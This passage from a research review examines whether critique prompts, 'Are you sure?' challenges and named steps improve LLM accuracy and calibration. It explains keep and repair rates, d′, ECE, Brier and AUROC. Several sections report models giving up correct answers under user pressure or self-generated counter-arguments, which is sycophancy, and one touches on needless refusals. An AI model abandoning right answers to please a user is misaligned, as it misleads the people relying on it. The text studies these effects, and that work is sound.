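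The large improvement came from using code to solve the maths and financial problems, which raised the score to 28.0%. For one competition problem, whose answer was 392, Qwen wrote three short programs that searched for the answer by brute force. Two printed 392, one printed 776, and the system took the majority answer. Qwen had answered 0 both when it responded directly and when it used Self-Refine. Because the code method combined both parts of the third view, several attempts and a result from outside the model, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

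A separate comparison on the same 300 problems, with different scoring, measured how many tokens critique uses. Direct answers were right 26.9% of the time and took about 2,000 tokens each. Self-Refine reached 27.2% with about 8,400 tokens, and Reflexion reached 27.8% with about 32,000. Reflexion's gain of less than one percentage point is small for 16 times as many tokens, although the comparison did not include a vote that used the same number of tokens.

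Fan Huang's explanation is that the models can't recognise their own errors, since all nine ways of checking that were tested accepted at least 76% of wrong answers. But a version whose checker had access to the correct answer still accepted 87%, which suggests that something other than the models' judgement was also at fault.

### Where checking is easier than answering

A defender of critique can reply that voting wastes information. If the model usually gets a question wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, but a model that can recognise the error could still correct it. This requires checking an answer to be easier than finding one, as it is for many puzzles. For example, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula with 40 clauses can take a long search, but checking proposed values only requires reading 40 short clauses.

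The results from Stav and colleagues fit this reply. On these logic puzzles, self-correction removed about 66% of the original errors, averaged over five models, and made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On harder reasoning and academic questions, where checking is less straightforward, it made right answers wrong in up to 13.25% of cases.

They found a similar pattern within a benchmark of 23 kinds of reasoning task. Two language models rated how easy each task's answers were to check and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from self-correction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning. Self-correction raised accuracy by 10.1 points on counting objects, which is easy to check, and lowered it by 4.3 points on recommending films, which is hard to check and needs little reasoning.

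The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on puzzles about who lives in which house, which the raters considered harder to check than most of the tasks, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. These puzzles ranked highest for reasoning, and the model may simply have benefited from a second chance to work through them. The prompts make this more likely, because on this benchmark the drafting prompt told the model it was "a precise short-answer engine", and only the revision prompt said it could think step by step. Huang and colleagues had found a similar flaw in Self-Refine.

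The difference in prompts doesn't explain the whole gain either. On a set of expert-level academic questions, the drafting prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, and average accuracy still rose from about 17% to 21%. But Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with fresh attempts on any task. They also set the models to give their most likely output each time, so almost all the variety came from the critique and revision prompts. A vote among several more varied attempts might have matched the gain on the academic questions.

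It is less likely to have done so on the logic puzzles, where the gains were much larger. The stronger rival for those puzzles is a method that generates several solutions, checks each one against the formula and keeps one that passes. This method uses the same ability to check but doesn't ask the model to explain or repair its error. The revision prompt for the puzzles also included an instruction to check "each clause one by one", a named step aimed at a particular kind of error. The puzzles may therefore support the first view as much as they count against the third, but only a comparison with a plain request to reconsider could show that.

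The best way to use a fixed amount of computation may also vary from question to question. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) treats revision and resampling as competing uses of the same computation, and cites earlier work that divided it between them according to each problem's expected difficulty. Revision makes the most sense when the model can tell a good answer from a bad one.

When a model can't easily check its answer, a request to revise may produce change for its own sake. In a word game that Stav and colleagues tested, a model had to give a one-word clue that would lead another player to certain words. Any clue can seem improvable, and no simple test shows whether it will work. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

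## Whether wording improves judgement or only the willingness to change an answer

A critique prompt might improve a model's judgement about which answers are wrong, or it might only make the model readier to change any answer. Both effects produce repairs, because a model that changes more answers will change some wrong ones, so a rise in repairs is not enough to show better judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaced nearly all its clues in that word game, was willing to change its answers but didn't pick out the bad ones.

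### Keeping and repairing

Accuracy after a review depends on accuracy before it and on how many right answers the model keeps and how many wrong ones it repairs:

accuracy after = accuracy before × keep rate + (1 − accuracy before) × repair rate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived this identity in *Confidence v.s. Critique* and used it to compare models. In an invented example, a model given a cautious prompt keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 15% of its wrong ones, while the same model given a severe prompt keeps 85% and corrects 35%.

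| Accuracy before review | After the cautious prompt | After the severe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | 70% |
| 40% | 47% | 55% |

The cautious prompt does better than the severe one when the model's initial accuracy is above two-thirds, and worse when it is below. Two research teams could therefore test the same prompts, one team on easy questions and the other on hard ones, and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

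When Yang and colleagues repeated a set of commonsense questions to GPT-4 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4%. The model corrected 52.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 81.7% of its right ones. If its starting accuracy had been 40%, the same two rates would have raised it to 64%. The rates would probably change on harder questions, though. With one prompt, Llama 3 8B corrected 44.9% of its errors in grade-school maths but only 13.1% on a test of academic knowledge.

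Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, offers a way to separate judgement from willingness:

d′ = z(repair rate) − z(1 − keep rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it. If a model changes right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is zero, however many it changes. The cautious prompt has a d′ of 0.61 and the severe prompt 0.65, so the two differ almost entirely in willingness. The formula suits questions with two possible answers, where changing a wrong answer always repairs it. With more options, a model can recognise an error and replace it with another, and a low repair rate may then reflect missing knowledge. (Stated confidence raises the same issue, since a model can lower all its ratings without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.)

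### Reassurance and doubt

Yang and colleagues tried three review prompts on Llama 3 8B. One repeated the question. The second was "I think your answer is likely to be correct", followed by a request for a refined final answer. The third was "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again."

| Review prompt | Kept | Repaired | Grade-school maths | Academic knowledge | Yes-or-no questions |
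|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 71.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Question repeated | 90.9% | 29.3% | 78.1% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| "Likely to be correct" | 96.2% | 14.6% | 75.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| "Are you sure?" | 67.8% | 48.7% | 69.1% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

(The keep and repair rates are averages over the three test sets. The accuracies for the last two prompts follow from the identity.)

Reassurance raised the keep rate and lowered the repair rate, and doubt did the opposite. Neither improved the model's judgement. On the yes-or-no questions, d′ was 0.55 when the question was repeated, 0.42 with reassurance and 0.43 with doubt. The model repaired the most errors with the doubtful prompt, but it was less accurate on every test set than with no review.

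Yang and colleagues' third prompt, which they call a critique prompt, is a generic instruction to reconsider and doesn't ask for a critique. Researchers might use such an instruction as the baseline for a structured scaffold. If the scaffold did better, it might be because it sounds less doubtful, not because of its named steps. However, this evidence comes from one small model, and others may respond less strongly to the same words.

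Adding worked examples to the prompt produced the same trade-off, but training did not. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on some examples that kept a right answer and others that corrected a wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, the model then kept 83.7% of its right answers and corrected 57.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 75.8% and 42.8% after ordinary training on the same task. That raises d′ from 0.52 to 1.18. Training can therefore improve judgement, at least in that model, although none of these prompts did so in Llama 3.

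### Five wordings, three models

In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024), Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues tested more wordings on more models. Three small models answered 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and then reviewed their answers.

| Review prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 55.6% | 36.1% |
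| Is it correct? (one-word reply) | 55.1% | 51.2% | 30.9% |
| Is it wrong? (one-word reply) | 52.5% | 45.8% | 29.8% |
| Is it correct or wrong? (one-word reply) | 59.2% | 49.4% | 29.2% |
| Change it or keep it, with a reason | 59.8% | 52.1% | 30.7% |
| Evaluate it critically and look for errors | 63.7% | 43.4% | 33.3% |

Only one of the 15 combinations improved on the first answer. The wording that helped GPT-4o-mini was the worst of the five for Gemini. Gemini's score with that wording varied widely over three runs, but the wording does seem to lower it. When Liu and colleagues turned off the randomness in Gemini's output, the score still fell after self-critique, from 55.6% to 37.0%.

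The wording of the review prompt made much less difference when GPT-4o-mini had reasoned step by step before its first answer. It then scored 65.5% without a review and between 65.0% and 65.7% after one, depending on the prompt. Asking for reasoning at the start also raised the score more than the best review prompt did afterwards.

These prompts differ in several ways at once, including how much the model may write before it settles on an answer. "Is your previous response correct?" and "Is your previous response wrong?" allow a cleaner comparison because they differ by one word. Liu and colleagues tested this pair on medical, mathematical and general academic questions. For the mathematical and general academic questions, they also tried a version that asked for a brief explanation. Accuracy was lower with "wrong" in 13 of the 15 comparisons, higher in one and tied in one. Some of the differences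 are only about a point, and Gemini's maths scores are erratic enough that they may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Without those scores, accuracy was lower with "wrong" in 12 of 13 comparisons and tied in the other.

Wording had its most extreme effect in a test of political leaning. The models had to label 600 responses about US policy, half of them partisan and half moderate according to two larger language models. When asked whether a response was Democratic-aligned or Republican-aligned, Llama labelled 92.7% of the partisan responses as partisan, but also 98.0% of the moderate ones. When asked whether the response was moderate, it labelled only 6.3% and 4.0% as partisan, respectively. The new wording reversed most of Llama's labels, but Llama still could not tell the two kinds of response apart.

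GPT-4o-mini could tell partisan responses from moderate ones, but only with some wordings. When asked the first question, it labelled 100% of the partisan responses and 21.3% of the moderate ones as partisan. When asked the second, it labelled 1.0% and 0.3% as partisan. So a prompt that changes only a model's willingness can still matter a great deal, because an unwilling model does not use the judgement it has.

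Liu and colleagues also found that models that changed many of their wrong maths answers during review tended to change many of their right ones too, which fits a difference in willingness to change answers. But in the logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used, self-correction fixed most of the errors and made very few right answers wrong, which greater willingness alone could not have done.

### Attention to safety without reflection

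In their safety experiment, Liu and colleagues separated the effect of reflecting from the effect of what the model was told to reflect on. They selected 445 offensive French sentences that all three models had translated into English, and 482 harmless ones. Each model then reviewed its translations for safety. With the best wording, GPT-4o-mini withdrew 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones. Because of how the sentences were selected, the withdrawal rate for offensive translations could only rise from zero.

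As a control, Liu and colleagues applied the same seven wordings to the French sentence instead of the model's own translation, so the model considered safety without reflecting on anything it had written. GPT-4o-mini blocked at most 75.3% of the offensive sentences, and the wording that achieved this let through only 82.9% of the harmless ones. They conclude that reflection doesn't help the model detect more offensive content but does help it avoid needless refusals.

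However, those two results come from different wordings. When the control used the wording that had worked best for reflection, GPT-4o-mini blocked 54.2% of the offensive sentences and none of the harmless ones. When both used the same wording, the control was more accurate than reflection in 16 of the 21 combinations of seven wordings and three models, including all seven for Gemini. Reflection was more accurate for GPT-4o-mini with three wordings, by 1 to 9 points.

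Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from telling the model to consider safety, not from having it review its own work. This weighs against the view that any reflection is enough and gives some support to the view that an instruction's content matters, although a user could put that content in the first prompt and skip the review.

In one case from the same experiment, greater willingness to change an answer was worthwhile. When prompted to label its translation "safe" or "unsafe", GPT-4o-mini flagged 29.3% of the offensive translations. When a nearly identical prompt told it to either repeat the translation or refuse, it refused for 75.8% of the offensive translations. The share of harmless translations that it kept fell only from 99.9% to 97.8%.

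### "Are you sure?"

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Gupta, Jindal and colleagues describe the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models changed 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?" That figure doesn't show how often a model corrected a mistake and how often it gave up a right answer. Saadat and Nemzer therefore counted justified and unjustified changes separately in *Certainty robustness* (2026), where they challenged four models with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models gave up right answers under pressure and others kept them, and their accuracy before the challenge did not explain the difference.

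*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of a challenge from the effect of any answer supplied with it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-ups.

| Follow-up | Right answers kept, of 119 | Wrong answers repaired, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but don't change unless sure | 114 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly" | 107 | 4 |
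| "I think that's wrong" | 48 | 12 |
| The right answer, stated plainly | 109 | 57 |

The bare challenge made 71 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right. Making the model doubt its answer didn't give it a better one, but telling it the right answer corrected most of the errors. Other small models mostly followed the same pattern. A model that doesn't know a trivia fact can't work it out by reconsidering, so trivia questions give judgement less chance to help than a puzzle would.

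Gupta and colleagues also found that three small open models agreed with a user's claim 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the challenge named an answer. The position of an instruction to reply with only a letter also mattered. When the researchers moved it from the challenge to the original question, one model gave up right answers 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. That comparison used only 36 questions, and the instruction's wording changed slightly with its position, but the two models' responses differed by more than chance would explain.

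*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), the most careful study of newer models, replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 760,000 times, with and without a challenging line from the user. On moral questions, "Are you sure?" and two insults were among the weakest challenges. They changed the models' verdicts by an average of 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 12 to 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion. For two stronger challenges, which included an opinion or a direct denial, the effect was nearly 40 points larger when the model was already close to undecided than when it was certain.

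Moral questions have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used an arithmetic task. The model had to say whether a number would be larger or smaller than a threshold after many rounds of a simple calculation. When the user said "I don't think your answer is right", Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones. It appeared to do this by redoing the calculation. Only 15% of its replies showed numerical work when it wasn't challenged, but 70% to 91% did under four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies reached the right answer.

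Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and the wording determined whether it gave up right or wrong answers more often. When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. After "Are you sure?" it gave up wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points.

These results are the best evidence here that wording can improve answers beyond the effect of making a model more willing to change them. They don't show that the prompt has to challenge the model's answer, because Sonnet's improvement came with a fresh calculation and the control asked only for a final answer. A plain instruction to work the problem out again might have helped just as much, as the extra-attempts view predicts.

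Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. GPT-6 Astra, which reasoned before answering, changed only 2 of 24,000 moral verdicts, both after "Are you sure?". The wording of a review prompt can make little difference to a model this steady. On uncertain questions, Huang and Zhang also gave the model back answers it had reached in only a minority of its attempts, and "Are you sure?" then changed 8 of 44 free replies. That could be a sign of judgement, but there are too few cases to tell.

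### When the doubt comes from the model

A scaffold step such as "look for evidence against your answer" adds a complication because the model writes the challenge itself. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested how seven leading models responded to a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. They gave up the right answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model. Every model did so more often when the argument was attributed to the model itself, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

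These arguments always favoured a wrong option. A model looking for counter-evidence may instead find a good reason to change its answer, or report that there is none, so the flip rates overstate the danger of an ordinary scaffold. But they show how looking for counter-evidence could backfire. In the time-zone example, the search helps if the model remembers France's overseas territories. If the draft had already said France, the same search might produce a persuasive case for Russia.

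### Is "reconsider" ever neutral?

People seldom ask someone to reconsider an answer they accept, so the request usually suggests that something is wrong. Treating it as evidence of an error is reasonable if the person has noticed a problem. In most experiments, however, a program sends the same request after every answer, so the request gives no information about whether the answer is right. The model usually can't tell whether someone has noticed a problem or the request is automatic.

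Balanced wording doesn't reliably remove the hint. On the medical questions, "correct or wrong?" did better than either one-sided question for GPT-4o-mini, fell between them for Gemini, and did worst for Llama. Tran's request to answer again favoured keeping the first answer, because it warned against changing it, and it led to no corrections. Repeating the question may be the most neutral approach, and it gave the best results of the three prompts Yang and colleagues tested. But a model can change its answers even when the prompt doesn't challenge them. In the hardest part of the arithmetic task, Haiku changed about a quarter of its answers when Huang and Zhang asked only for its final answer.

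Experimenters can measure the effect of hinting at an error by comparing each prompt with a version that leaves out the words expressing doubt. A scaffold that asks the model to list assumptions, find counter-evidence and consider revising hints at an error several times. It could therefore correct more wrong answers than "please reconsider" simply by making the model more willing to change its answer. If it also kept at least as many right answers, greater willingness to change would not be enough to explain the gain.

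## Whether named steps improve calibration

A step that asks for a confidence rating can lower the model's stated confidence without improving its judgement, and the most common measure of calibration can't distinguish lower confidence from better judgement.

### Measuring calibration

That measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The experimenter sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten equal ones, and computes

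ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score, or average squared error, is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both. A third measure, AUROC, covers discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance.

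Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Lowering every confidence rating to 60% closes the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Sorting the answers into two groups, each rated at its own accuracy, also closes the gap and does help with that decision. Expected calibration error (ECE) is zero in both cases, so only the Brier score and AUROC distinguish them.

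A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because the score can also fall when more answers are right. A model that gets eight of ten answers right and gives each 60% confidence scores 0.20, even though its confidence is 20 points below its accuracy and has no discrimination, meaning it is the same for right and wrong answers. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) had one model diagnose another's recurring failures and rewrite its prompt. On a set of numerical questions, the Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.129, but accuracy rose from 72.3% to 84.0%. Giving every answer 84% confidence would have scored 0.134, so the new prompt may have improved discrimination only slightly, if at all. The study compared the new prompt with the initial one, not with a request to reconsider.

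### Asking a model to critique its confidence

*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a self-critique prompt aimed at calibration. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The next prompt included this response and instructed the model to reassess the question and its reasoning, considering "any potential ambiguities, logical steps, or overlooked aspects". The model then gave a new answer and rating, and repeated this for up to five rounds with all its earlier responses in context.

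Four models went through the five rounds on six sets of questions. Two sets asked for single facts, two required combining facts, and two were mathematics. Average calibration and discrimination got worse on the factual questions and improved slightly in mathematics. With the same prompt, Llama became less confident over the rounds and Qwen more confident, while the confidence of two reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output mostly held steady.

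For two of the models, Zong and colleagues also compared the prompt with training on critiques.

| Model and questions | ECE: first answer | ECE: self-critique | ECE: training | AUROC: first answer | AUROC: self-critique | AUROC: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, single facts | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 | 0.628 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, combined facts | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.644 |
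| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 | 0.571 | 0.578 | 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, single facts | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.598 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, combined facts | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 | 0.559 | 0.541 | 0.630 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, mathematics | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.328 |

A second version of the experiment asked the model how uncertain it was about the question instead of how confident it was in its answer. Across both versions, self-critique raised ECE in nine of twelve comparisons. AUROC rose in six and fell in six, and no change exceeded 0.02 except one drop of 0.043. The distilled DeepSeek model tended to be more confident in its wrong mathematics answers than in its right ones, and self-critique did not change this.

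The experiment didn't test a generic prompt to reconsider, so the only comparison was with the first answer. The prompt is also closer to a generic request than to a structured one, since it mentions three things to consider in one sentence and doesn't make the model work through them. The results count against this kind of review, but they provide little evidence about more detailed steps.

Training models on critiques worked better than prompting them to critique themselves. GPT-4o, given the correct answers, critiqued the smaller models' confidence on 2,000 questions, and the smaller models were then trained to produce those critiques. On questions that require combining facts, this improved ECE, AUROC and accuracy in both models. Models trained on those questions were also better calibrated in mathematics. But the critiques contained information about which answers were right, which the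 self-critique prompt lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that training is a better way to use the same critique.

A critique may not even be necessary for training. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained small models using only a number for each question, the share of ten attempts that were correct. On grade-school mathematics, AUROC for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06. The model also checked its own work in 20% of responses, up from less than 1.5%, although its training included no examples of checking. No prompt in this literature improves discrimination by nearly as much, though this model started at chance.

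Repeating a critique can make overconfidence worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two small models through repeated rounds of feedback and revision on questions from 57 academic subjects. ECE tended to rise with each round, and by the fifth round the models' most confident answers were less accurate than at the start. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, not from stated ratings. The study had no separate reconsider condition. It also reported neither Brier scores nor AUROC, so it can't show whether the models also became worse at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

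### Removing steps from a prompt

The best-known ablation of steps for calibration is in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They had the model list relevant facts, name sources for them, reason about them, and then answer, and they removed the steps in turn. Most of the ablation used GPT-3, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

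| Prompt | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30.3 | 54.6 |
| All steps | 22.8 | 47.0 |
| No sources | 28.4 | 60.5 |
| No reasoning about the facts | 29.5 | 70.5 |
| Neither | 26.4 | 72.3 |

MacroCE averages how far confidence falls short of 100% on right answers and how far it exceeds zero on wrong ones. Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount increases the shortfall and reduces the excess equally, so MacroCE doesn't change. It therefore depends only on the difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers, which makes it a rough measure of discrimination, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a measure of calibration.

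On that reading, the full prompt separated right from wrong answers better than the bare question did, and removing either step made the separation worse than with no steps. This is the most direct evidence that a named step can affect this separation. But removing a step also shortened the text the model wrote before answering, and the experiment did not include a generic prompt to reconsider or a placebo prompt. The results have no confidence intervals. The confidence scores came from the model's word probabilities because its stated ratings were too poor to use.

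The full prompt also led the model to add remarks such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence". It was right on 25% of the questions where it made such a remark and 67% of the others. With "let's think step by step", the figures were 60.2% and 69.9%. Some of the gap under the full prompt may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and would have marked "it is not possible to answer" as wrong.

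*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on four newer models, using questions on academic subjects, trivia and grade-school mathematics. The table gives averages across the models.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and rate confidence | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| The same, then check whether the answer is correct | 63.4% | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.668 |
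| Fact-and-Reflection | 70.0% | 0.221 | 0.233 | 0.683 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| The same, with scored feedback on past ratings | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

"Let's think step by step" names no steps, but it did better than Fact-and-Reflection on all four measures. Checking whether the answer was correct, the closest method here to a generic request to reconsider, matched Fact-and-Reflection on ECE and almost matched it on the Brier score. These results favour the view that a scaffold's particular contents don't matter much.

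However, the averages combine results from non-reasoning and reasoning models. Fact-and-Reflection improved calibration for the non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, which also became much more accurate. It slightly increased ECE for the reasoning models, from 0.101 to 0.106 for o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.194 for gpt-oss-20B. The first two models may have benefited simply because they could work through the problem before answering. Llama got 12.8% of the mathematics problems right when it had to answer directly and 85.1% when it could think step by step.

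In the last row of the table, each model read a record of its confidence and scores on 50 earlier questions before each new question. Adding this record to step-by-step reasoning improved calibration, reducing ECE by about a fifth, but worsened discrimination, lowering AUROC. The feedback apparently taught the models how confident to be in general, but not which answers to doubt.

More structure can also do harm. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts with a control prompt, but not with a request to reconsider. It reports that most prompts changed the Brier score little or not at all. However, a detailed procedure for combining conditional odds, written by a forecaster with an outstanding record, worsened the score by 0.023, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

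### Asking for reasons against the answer

Of the steps in the time-zone scaffold, the search for counter-evidence seems most likely to improve calibration, because looking for ways an answer could be wrong should lower the model's confidence in weak answers. The evidence so far concerns models' average confidence.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated each other and repeatedly rated their chances of winning. Their confidence normally rose by 10 or 11 percentage points during a debate. When the prompt told them to consider explicitly why the opponent could win, it rose by only 3, from 67% to 70%. Only one side can win, so average confidence should have been 50%, and the models were still about 20 points too confident. Other changes reduced the rise by less. Making a model seem weaker relative to its opponent, without asking for reasons against its case,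 limited the rise to 6.7 points. The experiments did not test a generic prompt to reconsider. They also don't show whether the debaters who went on to lose lowered their confidence more than those who won.

That last question matters because models can overreact to opposition. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that advice against a model's answer moved its confidence more than twice as much as advice in favour, with weights of −0.41 and 0.17 when the model couldn't see its original answer. The advice came from outside, so the effect may differ when a model writes the objection itself. If it is similar, searching for counter-evidence could lower confidence in right answers about as much as in wrong ones, which would still reduce ECE in an overconfident model.

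*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), a study of calibration, used a plain request to review, "Recheck all your answers", on problems with several solutions. It also tried a simple prompt to explore further, which improved calibration on timetabling problems but not on problems of choosing numbers that add up to a target. Comparing these two prompts wouldn't isolate the effect of a critique step, because the prompt to explore produces new solutions instead of reviewing existing ones.

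### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked for a confidence rating, announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected payoff from answering is 2p − 1, so it should answer only if p is above 0.7. The payoffs appeared only in the prompt and were not used to train the model.

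Whenever a model abstained, the experimenters then made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. Their main measure was the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on questions about often obscure facts. It adds d′, the measure from signal detection theory, here applied to withholding an answer instead of changing one. (The d′ values follow from the published rates.)

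| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Wrong minus right withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| No payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| No principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| No confidence rating | 25% | 26% | 0.30 | 1.0 |

*I-CALM* concludes from the fourth column that all three components help the model choose what to withhold, but that column also changes when a model merely becomes more willing to abstain. Judging by d′, the payoffs and the principles mostly affected the model's willingness to abstain, and only removing the confidence rating made it worse at picking out its errors. Many scaffolds include "Rate your confidence" as a step, so this result gives some support to the named-steps view. However, the result comes from one model on one set of questions, and d′ is less reliable for comparing prompts with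 such different abstention rates.

GPT-5 mini doesn't seem to have calculated expected payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the break-even confidence for answering from 70% to over 99%, but the model withheld 48% of its wrong answers at the lower penalty and 47% at the higher one. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect.

Results on other models were more favourable to the full prompt. The baseline simply withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence, and it answered as many questions as the full prompt did. On the main measure, the full prompt scored 0.49 against the baseline's 0.28 with Llama 3 8B, and 0.38 against 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 0.44 against 0.48 with GPT-5 mini.

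The study did not test a prompt asking the model to reconsider. The closest prompt only gave the model permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain. It scored 0.35 with GPT-5 mini but was useless with Llama, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

### What rescaling hides

Researchers often correct confidence ratings after the fact. They use graded answers to measure how often the model is right at each confidence level, then replace each rating with that accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time when it says 90%, every 90% becomes 60%. This is useful in deployment but can spoil a comparison of prompts. In the worked example, it turns the first row of the table into the second, which erases the advantage of any prompt that had reduced overconfidence on its own. Since all three rows then have an ECE of zero, ECE can't show that the third has better discrimination.

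*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a low ECE can be. Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence on a set of academic questions had an ECE of 0.076 and an AUROC of 0.809. A rescaling method that replaces all the ratings in a bin with a single number reduced ECE to 0.004 but also reduced AUROC to 0.575, leaving the ratings almost perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for finding errors. AUROC fell much less with methods that preserve the order of the ratings.

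Rescaling also limits what the conflict forecasts can show about the five questions. Nemkova and Indukuri report near-identical Brier scores for all six conditions, but these are rescaled scores. They are consistent with no prompt having produced useful discrimination, but rescaling could have hidden a reduction in raw overconfidence. *Beyond Accuracy* has a similar limitation, because its lowest ECE came from rescaling after the last round of revision. That result shows that the overconfidence could be corrected, but not whether the revisions had harmed discrimination.

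Zhang and colleagues' own method supports the view that improvement comes from outside information. It looks up 50 similar past tasks on which the model had stated a similar confidence, finds how often the model succeeded, and shows the model this record before the model gives a new rating. On tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps, average AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.86. A record based on the model's own grades of its past work was less useful than one with no grades.

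For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest Claude model in the study, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement among ten attempts on all six sets of reasoning, coding and image questions. These confidence ratings were also already fairly well calibrated (ECE between 0.025 and 0.075), so a critique prompt has less to correct than in the small models that most of these experiments used.

### Whether any study isolates a step

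No study here isolates the effect of a named critique step on discrimination. Doing so requires changing one step without changing the prompt's length, how much the model writes or the answers themselves. The answers must stay the same because critique can change which ones are right. If a model repairs its obvious errors, the remaining errors are harder to spot, and AUROC can fall even though the model's judgement hasn't got worse. A difference in how often models keep or repair answers can therefore look like a difference in discrimination.

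Fact-and-Reflection and *I-CALM* come closest to testing whether named steps improve calibration, and in both, removing a step appears to have weakened discrimination. But Fact-and-Reflection's steps came before the answer and changed it, and *I-CALM* tested a rating, not a search for faults. Neither included a plain request to reconsider. The check in Fang and colleagues' experiment left accuracy almost unchanged, so the rise in AUROC from 0.641 to 0.668 is easier to interpret as better discrimination. That check asked only whether the answer was correct, and part of the gain may have come from measuring confidence as the probability of a "yes", a finer scale than the round numbers models tend to state.

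## Whether named steps make models more honest

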